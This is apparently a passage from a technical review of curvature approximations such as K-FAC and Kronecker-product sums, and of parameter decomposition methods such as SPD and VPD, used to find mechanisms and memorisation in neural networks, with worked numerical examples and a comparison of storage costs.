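This complicates the claim that memorised examples are sharp, since the weights must affect the scores strongly enough to make up for the loss of curvature. It also means a flat direction need not be rarely used. Suppose one mechanism is active on 10% of inputs, where the model's probability is 0.99, and another is active on 1%, where it is 0.5. If both affect the scores equally strongly, the exact average curvatures are 0.00099 and 0.0025, so the more widely used mechanism looks flatter. If each mechanism has its own directions,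 K-FAC gives 0.000099 and 0.000025, so its double penalty for rarity happens to make the more widely used mechanism look sharper in this example.

A large edit can do harm even where confidence is high and curvature is low. At a probability of 0.99, the correct label's score is about 4.6 above the competing label's, and the loss is 0.01. An edit that removed this difference would raise the loss to 0.69, but extrapolating from the slope and curvature at the starting point gives only 0.16. Setting coefficients to zero can be a large change of this kind. Bernstein and colleagues also note that their projection can move the weights far from the point where they measured the curvature.

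Two of Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is not the whole explanation. They compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate the eigenvectors of A. This measure does not depend on the model's confidence in its predictions. At the MLP input of layer 22, the top 10% of eigenvectors responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text, and the bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text. Gradients could affect this result only through the ordering of the eigenvectors.

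For facts, the edit changed accuracy by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but reduced it by 78% on the relation between a company and its chief executive, one of the rarest. This loss is what frequency would predict. If the model is less confident about rare facts, confidence alone would predict that they have higher curvature and so are better protected. The evidence is indirect, because the order of the relations came from a different model and only roughly followed their frequency. A better test would compare memorised and ordinary passages that the model predicts with equal confidence.

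### What a ranking can show

K-FAC's ranking can serve as a rough guide to how widely the model uses different directions in its weights. The results for recitation, rare facts and noise images fit this interpretation, although sharpness and confidence also affect a direction's rank. Determining what a direction does requires other evidence.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon directions could hold precise, sophisticated structure instead of memorised text or narrow tricks. For arithmetic, their main example, they cite one study in which language models add numbers with a trigonometric method and another in which the models use a collection of heuristics. Either method could use directions that matter on few inputs, so the fall in arithmetic scores does not show that the model had memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues also warn that numerical errors could affect the lowest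 eigenvalues.

Bernstein and colleagues exactly solve a linear model in which useful structure can end up at the bottom of the spectrum. Its inputs contain r informative features and d irrelevant ones with a variance of 1, and the model uses the irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels. With n training examples, an informative feature separates from the irrelevant ones only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)). If d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.2 then mixes with the irrelevant ones, so removing the low-eigenvalue directions also removes part of it.

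A ranking also cannot show which directions work together. Suppose two directions each have a curvature of 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each average is 0.1 whether those inputs are the same for both directions or different. If the directions affect unrelated parts of the prediction, even the exact curvature matrix can be the same in both cases. K-FAC also loses the pairing of activations with output gradients.

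In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested how well curvature identifies directions that belong together. He used 20 small networks whose mechanisms were known and whose weights other researchers had split into rank-one components. He grouped the components in several ways and scored each grouping from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Grouping by coactivation, which measures whether components matter on the same inputs, scored 0.99. Grouping by similarity under K-FAC scored 0.25, with a score of 0.80 on five of the networks and an average of about 0.06 on the other 15.

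Similarity measured with K-FAC was higher for a pair of components from the same mechanism than for a pair from different mechanisms about 94% of the time, but this was not accurate enough to recover whole groups. Mayner had predicted that a related measure, based on the Fisher matrix of the output gradients, would beat coactivation, but it scored no better than chance.

He also compared the groupings on a language model with 67 million parameters. One test prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the next word. Switching off all the components lowered the log-probability of "her". Switching only the relevant coactivation groups back on restored 99.9% of the loss, while the K-FAC groups restored 0.1%. Across the tests, the K-FAC groups disturbed unrelated text less but were consistently worse at isolating the components that a behaviour needed.

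On 27 other decompositions with planted mechanisms, coactivation scored no better than chance, while K-FAC scored 0.31. Coactivation did worse because the estimates of when each component mattered carried no useful signal in those models, whereas K-FAC still had partial information.

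## Descriptions of a network that keep inputs apart

Mayner's coactivation groups depended on an estimate of which inputs each component mattered on. A matrix averaged over inputs doesn't contain this information, however accurate the average is. The alternatives to K-FAC that need the least compute still average over inputs, but use better Kronecker factors or more of them. Methods that need more compute keep a separate gradient for each input, or split the weights into components and learn which inputs each one matters on.

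### The nearest Kronecker product

The simplest improvement is to use the Kronecker product closest to F. As described earlier, each of its factors depends on the other. Schnaus, Lee and Triebel (2021), in *Kronecker-Factored Optimal Curvature*, find both factors by power iteration:

1. Start with a random gradient factor S, scaled to norm one.
2. Set A to the average of aaᵀ, with each input weighted by gᵀSg.
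3. Set S to the average of ggᵀ, with each input weighted by aᵀAa, and rescale it to norm one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S stops changing, then do step 2 once more.

In the 60/40 example, suppose S starts with equal entries for the two mechanisms. Each round multiplies the ratio between the entries by 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, so after five rounds the first is 58 times the second. The procedure therefore converges to the nearest product given earlier, which contains only the larger mechanism. This matrix is closer to F than K-FAC's is, but it's worse for finding the second mechanism.

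Schnaus and colleagues compared K-FAC and the nearest Kronecker product with the exact block in networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and in the first two layers of a small convolutional digit classifier. The nearest product had the lower error, by a large margin in the convolutional layers. But in the hidden-layer networks, computing the nearest product for each batch and then averaging its two factors separately was worse than K-FAC for batches of fewer than about ten examples, because this treats the factors as independent across batches, just as K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent across examples.

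Koroko and colleagues ran a similar test on one layer in each of three autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The nearest Kronecker product was more accurate than K-FAC throughout training. On images of digits, K-FAC's relative error peaked at about 6.5, so a matrix of zeros, which has a relative error of 1, would have been closer. Errors this large can arise when inputs with large activations have small output gradients. For a single weight with a² = 100 and g² = 1 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half, the exact curvature is 100 and K-FAC's estimate is about 2,550.

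Computing the nearest product takes about 2k times as many operations as computing A and S, where k is the number of rounds, typically in the tens. Inverting it takes the same number of operations as inverting the Kronecker product of A and S. Koroko and colleagues limit the extra computation by updating the factors only once every 100 training steps and starting each update from the previous factors.

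### One term for each mechanism

A sum of Kronecker products can represent mechanisms that a single product cannot. Koroko and colleagues find the product nearest to F, subtract it from F, and find the product nearest to the remainder. In the 60/40 example, the first term contains the larger mechanism, the second contains the smaller one, and their sum is exactly F.

In general, n separate mechanisms need n terms. If mechanism i has input direction vᵢ, output direction uᵢ and average curvature cᵢ, then

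```
F  =  c₁ (v₁v₁ᵀ ⊗ u₁u₁ᵀ)  +  …  +  cₙ (vₙvₙᵀ ⊗ uₙuₙᵀ)
```

The rearrangement described earlier turns each term of F into a table of rank one. If the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ are linearly independent, and so are the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ, then the table for F has rank n. A sum of fewer than n Kronecker products has a table of lower rank, so it cannot equal F.

The error can fall slowly as terms are added. For the earlier layer with 100 equally frequent mechanisms, the best sum of k terms has a relative error of √(1 − k/100). The error is 99.5% with one term, 99.0% with two and 71% with 50. Storing 100 terms for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would take 13.4 gigabytes.

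A sum of more than two terms is also harder to invert. For A ⊗ B + C ⊗ D, one change of coordinates can turn A into the identity and make C diagonal, and another can do the same for B and D. The sum is then diagonal and easy to invert. A third term would generally not be diagonal in those coordinates. Koroko and colleagues use at most two terms. Using two terms approximated F better than using one and also trained the autoencoders faster. The nearest single product trained them no faster than K-FAC.

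Even when the sum equals F exactly, its terms need not be the mechanisms. In the overlapping example, let P = e₁e₁ᵀ and Q = wwᵀ. The two terms that the procedure finds are

```
F  =  ¼ (P + Q) ⊗ (P + Q)   +   ¼ (P − Q) ⊗ (P − Q)
```

The first term is K-FAC's matrix and the second is its error. Together they restore the correct pairing of activations with output gradients, but neither term belongs to one mechanism, and they contain no information about individual inputs.

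### Keeping one gradient per input

The exact block can be recovered from the individual gradients without storing it. Let Z be a matrix with one column per input, each containing that input's weight gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of inputs. Then F = ZZᵀ, which has a row and a column for every weight. The much smaller matrix ZᵀZ has a row and a column for every input, and its entry for inputs i and j is

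```
(aᵢ·aⱼ)(gᵢ·gⱼ) / N
```

ZᵀZ and F have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If x is an eigenvector of ZᵀZ, then Zx is an eigenvector of F, and the entries of x give each input's contribution. With ten inputs in the 60/40 example, the eigenvector for 0.6 has nonzero entries for the six inputs that use the first mechanism and zeros for the other four. Dangel's 2021 paper *ViViT* uses this low-rank form for the Gauss-Newton matrix. In that case, Z has one column for each combination of an input and a network output, unless labels are sampled.

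For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing a and g for 1,000 tokens takes 33 megabytes, and ZᵀZ takes 4 megabytes. For a million tokens, the vectors take 33 gigabytes and ZᵀZ takes 4 terabytes. A small sample needs less memory but may miss rare mechanisms. A mechanism active on one token in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens.

The eigenvectors can still mix overlapping mechanisms, because they are the eigenvectors of F. Keeping the gradients separate allows a search for other directions, so that each gradient can be described with only a few of them. In the overlapping example, the gradient P has components of 0.87 and 0.5 along the two eigenvectors, so using only the larger one leaves an error of 50%. With P and Q as the directions, each input needs only one of them.

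Chrisman and colleagues search for such directions with a method called local loss landscape decomposition. Each training step has four parts:

1. For each input in a batch, choose another input at random and compute how the difference between the two outputs changes with the weights, holding the second output fixed.
2. Multiply this gradient by a learned matrix, which gives one coefficient per direction.
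3. Keep the largest coefficients in the batch, for example the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the gradients from the remaining coefficients and adjust the directions to reduce the error.

Chrisman and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that squeezes five features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. It found five directions, and moving the weights along each one mainly changed the output for a single feature. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which they attribute to interference between features that are active together.

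The method also recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly in harder toy networks, including some whose circuits share weights. The results for a real transformer and a convolutional network are preliminary. A direction describes only small changes to the weights. Moving far enough along one could switch off a feature in the first toy network, but this is harder when the loss has a more complicated shape.

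### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides the weights, rather than their gradients, into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and a few must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on an input and keeps those with the largest effects.

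*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested this method on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One compresses features into a small hidden layer, another computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads its representations over several layers. The method found the expected components in all three. But each component is a full set of weights, so it takes as much memory as the network itself. For a model with 67 million weights, 10,000 components would take about 2.7 terabytes.

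*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces this burden by splitting each weight matrix into patterns uvᵀ. A second network, the causal importance function, predicts each pattern's importance on each input as a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each pattern by a random number between its importance and 1, so a pattern with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be reduced by any amount. The training objective rewards low importances but also requires the altered network to give nearly the same output as the original.

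In the 60/40 example, suppose the weight matrix is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ. On an input with activation e₁, the second pattern contributes nothing to the layer's output, so its importance can be 0 while the first pattern's stays at 1. The importances therefore show which mechanism each input uses. They do not replace the curvature matrix, because they describe only the weights the network has, and an influence score also depends on the curvature in directions where those weights are zero.

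Removing the unimportant components by random amounts helps rule out false decompositions. Suppose a mechanism needs a single weight of 1. A false decomposition could have ten components, each with a weight of 1 and each used on a different tenth of the inputs, plus a leftover component of −9 to make the sum correct. Keeping only the "important" component would give the right output every time. When random amounts of the others remain, the total typically misses 1 by two or three, so training penalizes this decomposition.

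*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* succeeded on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones where the attribution-based method did poorly. But random removal is a weak test in a large model because it rarely finds the worst combination. In the example with ten components, the worst choice keeps all ten and removes the leftover, which gives 10 instead of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging amounts to remove, and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

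### A language model in 10,000 components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of their 67-million-parameter language model. They allowed 38,912 components, of which the decomposition used about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 on each token. When they trained decompositions with between half and four times as many components allowed, the number used, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is good evidence that the method does not use more components just because more are available.

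Keeping only the 205 components with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so these components leave out much of what it learned later. Also keeping random amounts of the other components gave a loss of 2.84, which the original model reached after 27% of its training compute.

The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components to remove. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320 steps, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would otherwise cancel, but they had hoped for more robustness than they achieved.

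The number of components in an explanation also depends on the test. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Fourteen components were enough for this prediction when everything else was removed, but not when an adversary chose what to remove. For the closing bracket after "< u", an explanation that had to withstand an adversary needed 162 components.

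VPD's results on attention are more encouraging. Its components usually spread across several attention heads, even though heads are a natural unit for studying a transformer. In the second layer, one query component and one key component together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced that attention, and removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores did so in every head where that attention had been strong. The two components matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so K-FAC's double penalty for rarity would hardly affect them. Other pairs are more selective, such as one whose key component responds to "it" and whose query component responds to forms of "to be".

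*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition are at about 100 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains decompositions on models with up to 8 billion parameters, with an average of 32 active components. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a related method to rewrite weight matrices as units with few connections, which researchers can select and test as circuits. Training a decomposition on a larger model shows that the computation is feasible, but not that the components are the model's mechanisms.

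### Gates and sparsity

One objection to parameter decomposition is that its components are fixed, while gates and attention make a weight's effect depend on the input. Suppose a pattern uvᵀ in a gated MLP has u = (1, 1), where the first output's gate opens only on French text and the second's only on English. On any input, half of the pattern has no effect.

The components stay fixed while their importance varies with the input. The pattern can split into (1, 0)vᵀ, which matters only on French text, and (0, 1)vᵀ, which matters only on English. VPD encourages such splits with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a component matters. For 50 French tokens and 50 English ones, the penalty is 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 666 for the single pattern and 2 × 50 × log₂(51) ≈ 567 for the two halves together. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty partly because some components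 seemed to serve two unrelated computations.

A similar reply works for attention scores. Before the softmax, the score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of components, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

```
score  =  Σ  (a₁·v_query) × k × (a₂·v_key)
```

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations at the two tokens. For each pair of components, k is a number that depends only on the head and the distance between the tokens. The score changes with the activations, while the components stay fixed.

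This reply is weaker for gates that open by different amounts. A component behind a gate may have an importance of 1 whether the gate's value is 0.5 or 2, because importance measures how much of the component can be removed without changing the output, not how large its effect is. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they trace how strongly components influence each other but do not explain the functions that connect them. Their model's MLPs also have no separate gate matrix, so the results do not test the gated case directly.

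A more basic objection is that all these methods look for components that few inputs use at a time, and may find them even if the network does not work that way. If every input uses two mechanisms in varying amounts, many different pairs of directions can describe the gradients equally well. Which components the methods find also depends on the strength of the penalty on importance. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it often needs tuning, since too high a value ruins the reconstruction and too low a value leaves too many components active. They are not confident that their measures of simplicity are the best ones.

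Estimates of when components matter can also fail, as they did in Mayner's 27 decompositions with planted mechanisms. Rarity remains a problem for these methods because they are trained on an average loss over the data. A component that matters on one token in a million has little effect on that loss, so training does little to correct the importance function's errors on that component.

### Comparing the costs

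The table gives the storage for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, at four bytes per number.

| Description | Storage | Pairing of activations with output gradients |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC, or the nearest single product | 134 MB | Lost, or kept only through unequal weights |
| EK-FAC | 201 MB | Kept along K-FAC's eigenvectors |
| Two Kronecker products | 268 MB | Kept for up to two separate mechanisms |
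| 100 Kronecker products | 13.4 GB | Kept for up to 100 separate mechanisms |
| Exact block | 1.1 PB | Kept, but averaged over inputs |
| a and g for a million tokens | 33 GB | Kept for each token |
| 10,000 rank-one components | 328 MB, plus the importance function | Replaced by each component's importance on each token |

The components take little storage, but learning them and their importances takes a lot of computation. Based on the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues give, their importance function has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the 28 million weights it helps to explain. They trained it on 13 billion tokens, and by a common rule of thumb, that alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. By comparison, Merullo and colleagues computed A and S from 20 million tokens without training anything. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing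 the computation by decomposing a model only on the kind of text that someone wants to study, but they have not tested this.

### When an average is enough

Many uses of curvature do not require knowing which input used which mechanism. An influence score, for example, depends on the curvature of the average loss, because training minimises an average. Computing the score would require averaging even a perfect record of every input. For influence scores, the remedy for K-FAC's errors is therefore a more accurate average, either from more Kronecker terms or from a solver such as ASTRA.

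Some questions can be answered with even less information. Suppose an engineer rounds a model's weights to save memory and wants to know how much the predictions will change on average. If the rounding errors are independent and equally large, the expected change depends only on the total curvature. K-FAC's total is exactly right in the 60/40 example. It is too high for the logistic unit, where the lengths of a and g vary together, but the engineer could correct it by averaging the product of their squared lengths. This requires one extra number per layer and no record of individual inputs.
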